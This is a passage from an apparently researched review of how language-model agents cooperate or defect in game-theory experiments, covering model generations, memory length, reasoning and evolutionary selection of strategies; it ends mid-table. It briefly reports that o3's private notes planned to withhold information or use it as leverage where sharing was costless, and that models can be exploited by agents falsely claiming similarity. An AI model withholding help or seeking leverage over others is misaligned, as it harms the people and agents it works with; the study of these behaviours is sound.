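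Among the cheaper models, which all faced the same opponents, OpenAI's became less cooperative with each generation and Google's became more so. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of moves, GPT-4.1 Mini in 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3%. The rate for the smaller Nano models fell from 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in version 2.5 and 56.8% in version 3.

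Affonso describes the decline in cooperation across OpenAI's models as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation fell about eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Affonso also warns that a firm upgrading between these two Mini models would see 33 times as much defection. Defection would actually rise from about 50% to 94% of moves, which is still a large change.

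The frontier models do not follow either trend. Cooperation in OpenAI's models fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. In Google's, it fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each release therefore needs its own test, because its behaviour cannot be extrapolated from earlier models.

The decline may also depend on how the models play. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four newer models from three companies wrote complete strategies instead of choosing moves one at a time, and a bias towards cooperation remained in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

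### Whether training by each company explains the differences

Affonso concludes that a model's willingness to cooperate comes mainly from its developer's training. In Affonso's account, all models learn similar logic and mathematics from similar text, which would explain why they perform alike in competitive games. Companies then train them further in different ways to make them helpful and safe, which could make some more cooperative than others. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models to follow a written set of principles. Its four larger Claude models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Their explanations were also more alike in wording than those of other companies' models, and they mentioned fairness more often.

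The published rates support this only in part. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the company accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation rates, and the rest is between models of the same company. Part of that 36% comes from differences in opponents, because four of Anthropic's six models played only fixed strategies. Among the 11 models from these companies that played in the larger field, the company accounts for about 13%, which is less than the 20% that assigning companies at random would give on average.

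A comparison within Anthropic shows how much the opponents matter. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, but Opus's opponents had just cooperated in 72% of the cases to which it responded, and Haiku's in only 50%. If Opus had responded in its usual way to Haiku's opponents, it would have cooperated in

0.50 × 92.8% + 0.50 × 4.5% ≈ 49%

of its moves after the first round. Haiku's rate in those rounds was about 37%, so the gap shrinks from about 31 points to 12. This is only a rough correction, since a model's own moves affect how often its opponents cooperate.

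Model size may also affect cooperation. In both the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families, the Nano model cooperated less than the larger Mini. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models and roughly 10,000 games, also reports that smaller models defected more than larger ones in the same series.

The strongest evidence that a model's developer affects how much it cooperates is that the four larger Claude models cooperated more than all five frontier models from OpenAI and Google. Those five cooperated between 23.0% and 56.2% of the time against the same fixed strategies. But the models differ in size, data and architecture as well as in behavioural training, and Affonso compared finished products, so the results can't show which of these differences caused the gap. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train copies of one base model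 in different ways and have them play the same opponents. Other experiments, including Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with older models, rank the companies differently.

### Societies of copies

Many users choose the same few models, so agents working for different people will often be copies of one another. Self-play, in which copies of the same model play each other, is a natural way to test a society where everyone uses that model, but it may not show how agents behave in a society with a mix of models.

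In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated fully with copies of themselves and with one another. When any of them met a model with 8 billion parameters, which usually defected, both players ended up defecting. If a share p of a society uses the small model and agents meet at random, the share of pairs that cooperate is (1−p)², rather than the 100% that testing the larger models only in self-play would have predicted. That is 81% when one agent in ten uses the small model and 49% when three in ten do.

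In these games, copies cooperate because their strategies happen to work well together. They don't need to know they are copies. An agent that knows it is playing a copy has a further reason to cooperate. If both players will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation gives each player a higher payoff.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, a player should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, which means cooperating with a copy. Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its action causes. Its choice doesn't cause the other player's, and defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so it should defect even against an exact copy.

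*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidential argument to players who are only partly alike. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects, a player gets 2s points on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is better when s is above one half.

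*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that models contributed differently in a repeated public goods game when told that they were playing against their own named model instead of just another AI agent. Za and colleagues varied the other player's identity separately from how likely it was to make the same choice, and found that only the expected match affected cooperation. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did, which is evidence against favouritism towards their own kind.

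Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, play a single-round game when told how similar the other agent is to them. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The benchmark *CoopEval* also found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. Kundu's team then told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, from 0% to 100%, and asked for ten decisions at each level. Six of the nine switched from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and they completed the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%.

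The other three didn't reliably cooperate, even when they knew they shared a model with the other player. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every similarity level. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, even at 100% similarity, reasoning that defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity but never at 100%. In one explanation, it argued that two identical reasoners would both recognise defection as the dominant choice and therefore defect.

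How much models gain from cooperation depends heavily on how their similarity is measured. When Kundu and colleagues based the similarity score on how often two models gave the same answers to moral dilemmas, the models recovered about 72% of the possible gain. Almost all of that gain disappeared when they based the score on a very hard test of expert knowledge, where the models' answers differed much more.

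The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. In some trials, the researchers told them the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how another agent will play. Of the five models in this test, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when the score was high, and GPT-5.4 mini ignored every score. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted the random scores but not the others, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%. An agent could exploit such models by claiming to be similar to them.

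## How memory and step-by-step reasoning affect cooperation

An agent that can't see earlier rounds can't reciprocate cooperation or defection, so each round becomes a separate game in which defection gives the higher payoff. One round of memory is enough for Tit-for-Tat. Liu, Li and colleagues found in *The Memory Curse* (2026) that language model agents often cooperate less when they can see more of the past. In theory, a longer record does no harm, because players can ignore the older rounds and use the same strategies that sustain cooperation with a short record.

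### From no history to eighty rounds

The study covers seven open models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, and four games. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt showed the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The prompt also stated a 99% chance of another round, which is far above the minimum at which the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. Agents had to aim for the highest long-run payoff and write out their reasoning before choosing. The researchers ran each setting three times.

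Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played a three-player public goods game, a Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player who claimed less gains 2 more points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

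The table shows cooperation rates for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 81.7% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
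| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Trust Game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

Seeing a little history usually raised cooperation a great deal, as classical theory predicts. When agents could see more than two past rounds, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues describe the other ten as staying at 95% or above, although Qwen fell to 90.2% in the Trust Game with ten rounds of history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B declined, and the other five models almost always cooperated once they could see a single past round. The other three games therefore account for 16 of the 18 declines.

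The 18 declines range from 3 percentage points for Mistral-7B in the Trust Game to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. In some cases, payoffs suffered less than the cooperation rate implies. Qwen cooperated in only 8.0% of its moves in the Traveler's Dilemma at eighty rounds, but it averaged 3.97 points a round. This suggests that both copies had mostly settled on claims of 4, which is much closer to the best joint result of 5 than to the worst of 2.

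Three runs per setting is a small sample. The copies react to each other, so an early defection can shape the rest of a run, and 500 rounds are not 500 independent observations. Llama 4 Scout's average of 45.8% in the public goods game at eighty rounds, for example, has a standard deviation of 24 points across its three runs.

### How one defection can have a lasting effect

Suppose two copies of a model cooperate until round 10, when agent A defects. Agent B retaliates in round 11, just as A returns to cooperation, and both cooperate in rounds 12 and 13. If the prompt shows the last two rounds, A's defection drops out after round 12 and B's after round 13, so in round 14 both agents see only cooperation. If the prompt shows the last eighty rounds, A's defection stays in every prompt through round 90 and B's through round 91. Until then, either agent may take the old defections as a reason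 to defect again, which would add another to the record.

Liu and colleagues propose that this is how long histories undermine cooperation. A simple calculation shows why length could matter so much. Assume that each visible defection raises each agent's chance of defecting in the current round by one percentage point. If agents see the last two rounds, one defection leads to 2 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 further defections on average, so defection dies out. If they see the last eighty, it leads to 2 × 80 × 0.01 = 1.6, so defections multiply. The calculation assumes that agents respond to the number of defections they see. If they responded to the proportion instead, each defection would have less effect in a longer record, and the extra length would make no difference.

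Some of the agents' written reasoning fits this account. In the public goods game with two visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that contributing could encourage others to contribute later. With twenty visible rounds, it wrote that it would contribute only after both other players had contributed together. If all three copies follow that rule after cooperation breaks down, none of them will contribute first. With eighty visible rounds, its reasoning in the last round only repeated the previous result.

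The effect may also occur in people. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shuangmei Ma and colleagues (2021) in which very long memory reduced cooperation among human participants.

### Testing the explanation

To see how reasoning changes with longer histories, the researchers searched about 378,000 pieces of the agents' written reasoning for words from two lists. One list had forward-looking terms such as "future" and "reputation", and the other had terms such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". At eighty rounds, forward-looking terms made up about 50% of the matches in the ten stable combinations and 34% in the other 18. A separate count found that GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer cooperative words at eighty rounds than at two. Its use of defensive words also fell slightly, so its written reasoning did not become more suspicious. But these counts don't establish whether the reasoning caused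 the behaviour. Agents stuck in mutual defection have little cooperation to write about, and the forward-looking list includes phrases about maintaining cooperation, which mostly suit agents that are already cooperating.

To test the effect of reasoning more directly, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. At eighty rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma. The cooperative move in the Traveler's Dilemma has a different label from the one in the training examples, so the model hadn't simply learned to repeat one label.

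The new model may still have learned to cooperate whatever the other player does. The researchers selected the training examples by their style of reasoning, not by the move chosen, but 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation. Copies of an unconditional cooperator would also reach 100% cooperation against each other. The study did not test the new model against a defector, which would show whether it still protects itself. It also did not train a second model on cooperative moves with other kinds of reasoning, which would show whether looking ahead matters.

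Long prompts can also make language models less accurate, which might explain the decline even if old defections played no part. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the history in the Trust Game at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | Real 80-round history | 78 rounds replaced | Real 2-round history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
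| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

The prompts were equally long, so length alone can't explain the low rates. All five models also cooperated more when given the invented record than when given a real two-round history, so a long memory can support cooperation if it records cooperation. But the test doesn't show that the models were reacting unreasonably to the real record, because any player that reciprocates should cooperate more with someone who appears to have cooperated 78 times in a row.

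In another test, agents with different amounts of memory played each other. When a Llama 4 Scout agent with a two-round memory played the Trust Game against one with an eighty-round memory, it cooperated in 32.3% of its moves and its opponent in 4.2%. The other four models tested showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Both agents in each game played the same rounds, so the events of the game alone can't account for the difference. Part of it may come from their roles, because the game's payoffs differ between the two players and the agent with the shorter memory was always Player 1.

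Results were less uniform in the public goods game, which treats all players alike. One GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory contributed in 37.7% of its moves, while its two long-memory partners contributed in 5.0%. For Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, the gap was less than one percentage point. Llama 4 Scout groups with mixed memories cooperated more (about 89% to 90%) than groups with only short memories (82.6%), so adding an agent with a long memory doesn't always reduce cooperation.

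Finally, the researchers told agents to give only their move, without written reasoning. At eighty rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. Llama 3.3's cooperation rate in the Trust Game at eighty rounds was 100% without reasoning and 6.9% with it. Gemma 3, however, never contributed to the public good without reasoning, but contributed in 53.0% of its moves with it. Liu and colleagues emphasise the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, which makes the effect look more consistent than it was.

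Nor does the decline need written reasoning. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 96.8% at two rounds to 25.3% at eighty in the Prisoner's Dilemma. (The GPT-OSS models are built to reason before answering, so the instruction may not have stopped them from doing so out of sight.)

### Reasoning in short games

Written reasoning also lowered cooperation when the model saw no past rounds. Llama 3.3 then always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it answered directly, but only 36.0% of the time when it reasoned first. Li and Shirado (2025) had earlier found the same pattern in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o a one-round public goods game in which four players each keep 100 points or contribute them all. Contributions double and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in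 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to reason in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
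|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Only the Claude comparison uses the same model with reasoning off and on, and cooperation there fell by just 4 and 6 points. The models in the other pairs also differ in training, which may account for some of their much larger gaps.

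In a single-round game, reasoning may reduce cooperation only because it makes models follow their incentives more closely. Repeated play tests whether they also take the value of future cooperation into account. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept contributing almost all the time, while groups of o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%. The two rates then moved closer together, and the group's overall rate settled below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

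Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a longer game. Seven agents each received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds, saw the last five rounds, and could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and then shared. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's o1-series and o3-mini models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini contributed the least, giving 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and its responses included the argument that keeping everything maximised its own payoff.

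Results for o3-mini complicate the conclusion that reasoning itself lowers contributions. The model's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The figure for the high setting comes from a single run, in which contributions swung widely, so it is weak evidence that more reasoning raises contributions. Still, the results suggest that the low contributions of OpenAI's reasoning models had some cause besides the amount of reasoning.

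### Newer reasoning models

More recent models don't show a general decline in cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated in 52.3% to 56.7% of moves. Three older models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o, cooperated in 42.9% to 56.8%.

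The newer models' cooperation depended strongly on the partner. They cooperated 91.2% of the time with a generous partner, which always rewarded cooperation and tolerated some defections. With an extortionate partner, which cooperated just often enough to encourage cooperation while taking the larger share, they cooperated only 17.7% of the time. The newer models also did better in a game where cooperating always pays more, which tested whether they understood the payoffs. They cooperated every time, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time.

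These results suggest that reasoning can help a model work out when cooperation benefits it, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. As de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the newer and older models also differ in training data, size and safety training. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every move, while the older models gave no explanations in the main runs. When the researchers reduced the newer models' reasoning, they still outperformed the older ones on the check, so some of the improvement probably came from training.

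When the same model is tested with and without extended reasoning, its overall cooperation rate changes little. In Affonso's study, the rate was half a percentage point lower with extended reasoning for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two points lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning may matter more for how models respond to particular information. Kundu and colleagues told models how similar the other player was and found that, with more reasoning effort, the models' responses came closer to what the researchers' theory predicts.

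Reasoning can also lead a model to withhold help when it gains nothing by doing so. In the tasks studied in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), sharing with other agents cost nothing and was always the better policy. Yet 39.3% of the private notes that OpenAI's o3 wrote before acting contained reasoning about withholding help, such as plans to hold back information or use it as leverage. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, nor Claude Sonnet 4 wrote any such notes.

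## What happens when successful strategies are copied

If one kind of agent earns more for its users than another, other people have a reason to switch to it, so the mix of strategies in a society can change even if no agent learns anything. Researchers study this by simulating populations in which high-scoring players are copied.

### The Moran process

The statistician Patrick Moran described the process that now carries his name in 1958, as a model of genetics. It changes a population one member at a time. Willis and colleagues used it in their 2025 study with 12 players, repeating three steps:

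1. Every player plays a match against each of the other 11, and its total score is its fitness.
2. The program chooses one player to copy. A player with twice the fitness of another has twice the chance of being chosen.
3. The copy replaces a random member of the population, whatever that member's score.

The process stops when all 12 players are the same kind. No new kinds appear, so a kind that dies out can't return.

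Chance strongly affects the outcome in a population this small. If all kinds earned the same, each of the 12 original players would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the entire final population. A kind that starts with four players would therefore win one-third of runs, and one that starts with eight would win two-thirds. A kind has an advantage only if it wins a larger share of runs than its share of the starting population.

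### Attitudes and prompt styles

In this study, three attitudes compete: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the strategies for each. A player keeps its attitude from match to match but draws one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random each time. The process therefore compares the typical results of asking for each attitude rather than searching for the best single strategy. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with 10% noise in half of the settings.

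The three prompt styles are Default, Refine and Prose. In Default, the model reads a description of the game in game-theory terms and writes a strategy with a given attitude. In Refine, it criticises and rewrites the Default strategy. In Prose, it plans for a real-world situation with the same incentives, then turns that plan into a strategy for the game.

Cooperative and neutral strategies were almost the same. Both usually cooperated first and then roughly followed Tit-for-Tat, while aggressive strategies usually defected first. When Willis and colleagues entered all three types in a tournament with 11 standard human-written programs, the aggressive strategies scored poorly and the other two did well.

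### A worked example

The table gives the average points per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the Default prompt, without noise. Each column shows what a player with that attitude earns against each kind of opponent.

| Opponent | Aggressive player | Cooperative player | Neutral player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

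An aggressive player outscores a cooperative one when they meet, by 2.09 to 1.55. But fitness depends on a player's total against everyone. In a population with four players of each attitude, an aggressive player meets three others of its own kind and four of each other kind, while a cooperative player meets four aggressive players, three cooperative ones and four neutral ones. Their totals are

aggressive: 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 ≈ 22.8

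cooperative: 4 × 1.55 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.99 ≈ 27.2

A neutral player's total is about 27.1. The chance that the next copy is aggressive is therefore about 30%, compared with 33% if all attitudes scored equally. With random replacement, the number of aggressive players falls in about 23% of steps, rises in about 20% and stays the same in the rest. Aggression is at a mild disadvantage but can still win through luck, and it won 14 of the 100 runs that started this way.

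With eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, the totals become

aggressive: 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 ≈ 21.4

cooperative: 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 ≈ 21.4

A neutral player also earns about 21.4. Aggression now has neither an advantage nor a handicap, and it won 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share of two-thirds. (The published shares for this setting add up to 102%, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

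Eight aggressive players is also the tipping point. With nine, an aggressive player earns about 21.0 points on average and the others about 19.9, so aggression tends to spread. With seven or fewer, the others earn more. A calculation that follows these averages through every possible step gives aggression a 21% chance of winning if it starts with four players and a 61% chance if it starts with eight. Chance could explain the differences from the observed 14% and 66%, since a share based on 100 runs is typically off by four or five percentage points.

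The same pattern held for both models and all prompt styles. Aggression won between 4% and 19% of runs from a balanced start without noise, and between 35% and 66% from an aggressive majority.

### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, increasing the runs in each setting from 100 to 500. The first column shows how often each attitude won from a balanced start without noise. The other columns show only how often aggression won. If all attitudes earned the same, aggression would win 33% of runs from a balanced start and 67% from an aggressive majority.

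| Model and prompt | Balanced: aggressive / cooperative / neutral | Balanced, with noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | 2 / 49 / 49% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose | 5 / 48 / 47% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | 23 / 39 / 38% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | 2 / 49 / 48% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
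| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 24 / 47 / 30% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine | 21 / 47 / 32% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Default | 14 / 42 / 45% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Prose | 19 / 43 / 38% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine | 27 / 40 / 33% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | 2 / 53 / 45% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | 12 / 45 / 43% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
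| GPT-5.4 Mini, Refine | 4 / 70 / 26% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

Cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 balanced settings without noise, and the neutral attitude did in the other two. This count is weak evidence because cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that either can finish ahead by luck. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the Default prompt, the order depended on four runs out of 500. Aggression's results are better evidence of a bias towards cooperation. Without noise, aggression won a smaller share of runs than its starting share in all 12 balanced settings and in all 12 that began with an aggressive majority.

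The choice of prompt mattered at least as much as the company behind the model, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes as the strongest correlate of the outcome. In runs that started with an aggressive majority and had no noise, aggression won on average 24% of the time under the Default prompt and 51% under each of the other two, a gap of about 28 percentage points. The averages for the four models span about 21 points, from 32% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

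### Why noise helps aggression

Noise raised aggression's share of wins in all 12 settings when the starting population was balanced. When the population started 67% aggressive, aggression's share of wins under noise exceeded 67% in three settings, reaching 77%, 73% and 70%, though the excess in the 70% case is small enough to be chance.

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression. A defection that breaks a run of mutual cooperation is clearly deliberate when there is no noise, but with noise it may have been an accident. The other player therefore has less reason to retaliate, and an aggressive player can defect more often without being punished.

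Their payoffs for the Default prompt suggest a simpler cause, that noise damages cooperation between cooperative players. Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round from each other without noise and only 2.07 with it. In a balanced population, this and similar losses cut a cooperative player's total from 26.5 to 20.6. An aggressive player's total barely changed, going from 16.1 to 16.7, so aggressive players gained ground mainly because cooperative ones did worse. The masking explanation fits the Prose prompt better, because ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies there earned more from cooperative opponents with noise (2.53 points a round) than without it (2.29).

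In the newer experiment, models wrote separate sets of strategies for the noisy game, so some of the change between the columns may come from differences between the strategies.

### What self-critique changes

Self-critique made aggressive strategies more competitive. Zúñiga Bolívar measures this by dividing the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, so a ratio of 1 means they do equally well. Going from Default to Refine raised the ratio for all four models: from 0.61 to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.51 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.81 to 0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.45 to 0.58 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Aggression also won more often. The largest increase was for Claude, where aggression's share of wins from an aggressive majority rose from 12% to 59%.

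Both studies warn that self-critique, a technique for writing better strategies, could push a society towards aggression. But the rewritten strategies earned more largely because they cooperated more. Under the Default prompt, two of Claude's aggressive players defected in every round and earned 1 point each. After self-critique, they earned 2.43 points each, not far below the 3 points for full cooperation. A population taken over by aggressive players would therefore cooperate much more under the self-critique prompt than under the Default prompt.

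Suppose that neutral populations earn as much as cooperative ones. Starting from an aggressive majority, the final population under the Default prompt then averages

0.12 × 1.00 + 0.88 × 2.98 ≈ 2.7 points a round.

Under Refine, the average is

0.59 × 2.43 + 0.41 × 3.00 ≈ 2.7 points a round.

Aggressive strategies win almost five times as often after self-critique, but the players end up about equally well off. Both studies count how often each attitude wins, which hides this similarity.

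### Many runs with one set of strategies

With 500 runs, chance typically moves a percentage by about two points. More runs would reduce this error, but every run for a given model and prompt draws on the same 75 strategies. If the model wrote another 75, the payoffs would be different, and more runs with the original 75 can't show by how much.

Suppose the average scores of individual aggressive strategies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points a round. The average of 25 such strategies then varies by about 0.5/√25 = 0.1 points from one set to the next. Over 11 matches, this adds up to 1.1 points, a quarter of the gap between aggressive and cooperative players in the worked example. More runs with the same set would not reduce this uncertainty. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore limits the conclusions to the particular strategies that the models wrote.

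A correction to the study gives some idea of how much the set of strategies can affect the outcome. In the first version, an error left Gemini 3.1 Pro with only 7 strategies under Refine and 21 under Prose. After the model wrote full sets of 75, the most frequent winner under Refine changed from neutral to cooperative.

Differences between companies in this experiment could reflect coding as well as strategy, because each company's model converted its own strategies into code. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) avoided this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to convert the strategies of four Chinese models. Under the Default prompt, from a balanced start without noise, aggressive strategies won 9% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for GLM-5.1, 2% for Kimi K2.5 and 1% for Qwen3-Max.

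The study reports that four of the six differences between pairs of these models are statistically significant. But the test treats the 500 runs as the sample, so it can show only that the four sets of strategies differ, not whether the models would differ again with new sets. Results from the other prompts give reason to doubt that they would, since Qwen's figure was 1% under Default but 14% under Prose and 12% under Refine.

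As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 convert 8 of each set of 75 strategies again and repeated the runs. The most frequent winner changed in 5 of 12 settings, always between cooperative and neutral, and aggression's share never moved by more than four points. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since the two attitudes had been nearly tied. The check also reused the same written strategies, so it didn't measure the larger uncertainty about how results would vary if the models wrote new ones. Researchers could measure that by having each model write many separate sets and comparing the results.

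### Selection among moves chosen one at a time

Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments applied selection to models that chose each move as they played. The basic tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the advanced ones used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one final tournament included Claude 3 Haiku. These models are now several generations old. Most tournaments started with 24 players, made up of two copies each of two models and ten classic strategies, and the population went through five phases. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round and lasted at most 30 rounds.

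Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros updated the whole population at once. They divided each kind's average score per move by the average across all kinds, squared the result and multiplied it by the kind's current number of players:

new number = old number × (kind's score / average score)²

They then rounded the number of players of each kind to a whole number. If the total was no longer 24, they removed players of the lowest-scoring kind or added players of the highest-scoring kind.

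Squaring makes selection stronger, but rounding can hide differences in score. A kind with two players grows to three only if 2 × (relative score)² is at least 2.5, which requires a score about 12% above average. It shrinks to one only if its score is more than 13% below average. With a 25% chance of ending, the population with the advanced models did not change at all in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this chance as a sweet spot for stability, but the update rule would give the same result if some kinds consistently scored 5% or 10% more than others.

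The tournament with a 75% chance of ending had a much clearer outcome. By the fifth phase, only 16 Gemini players and 8 players of Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which is Tit-for-Tat that starts by defecting, remained. Gemini defected in 98% of its moves, as theory predicts for such short games. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and disappeared after the second phase. The survivors earned few points, because two players that both start by defecting earn only 1 point a round from each other.

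Cooperative strategies did better when each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Among the advanced models' opponents, the most successful was Bayesian, a program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and chooses the best response. It grew from two players to seven, while GPT-4o mini grew to three and Gemini stayed at two. In the basic tournament, Win-Stay Lose-Shift finished with six players and Grim Trigger with five. When the researchers put a randomly moving player back into the population in every phase, Bayesian and Generous Tit-for-Tat led with four players each, and Gemini had three.

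The models also had distinct styles. The final tournament had four players each of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bayesian and a random player. The table gives the language models' cooperation rates overall and after two kinds of rounds.

| Model | All moves | After cooperating while the other defected | After defecting while the other cooperated | Players in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
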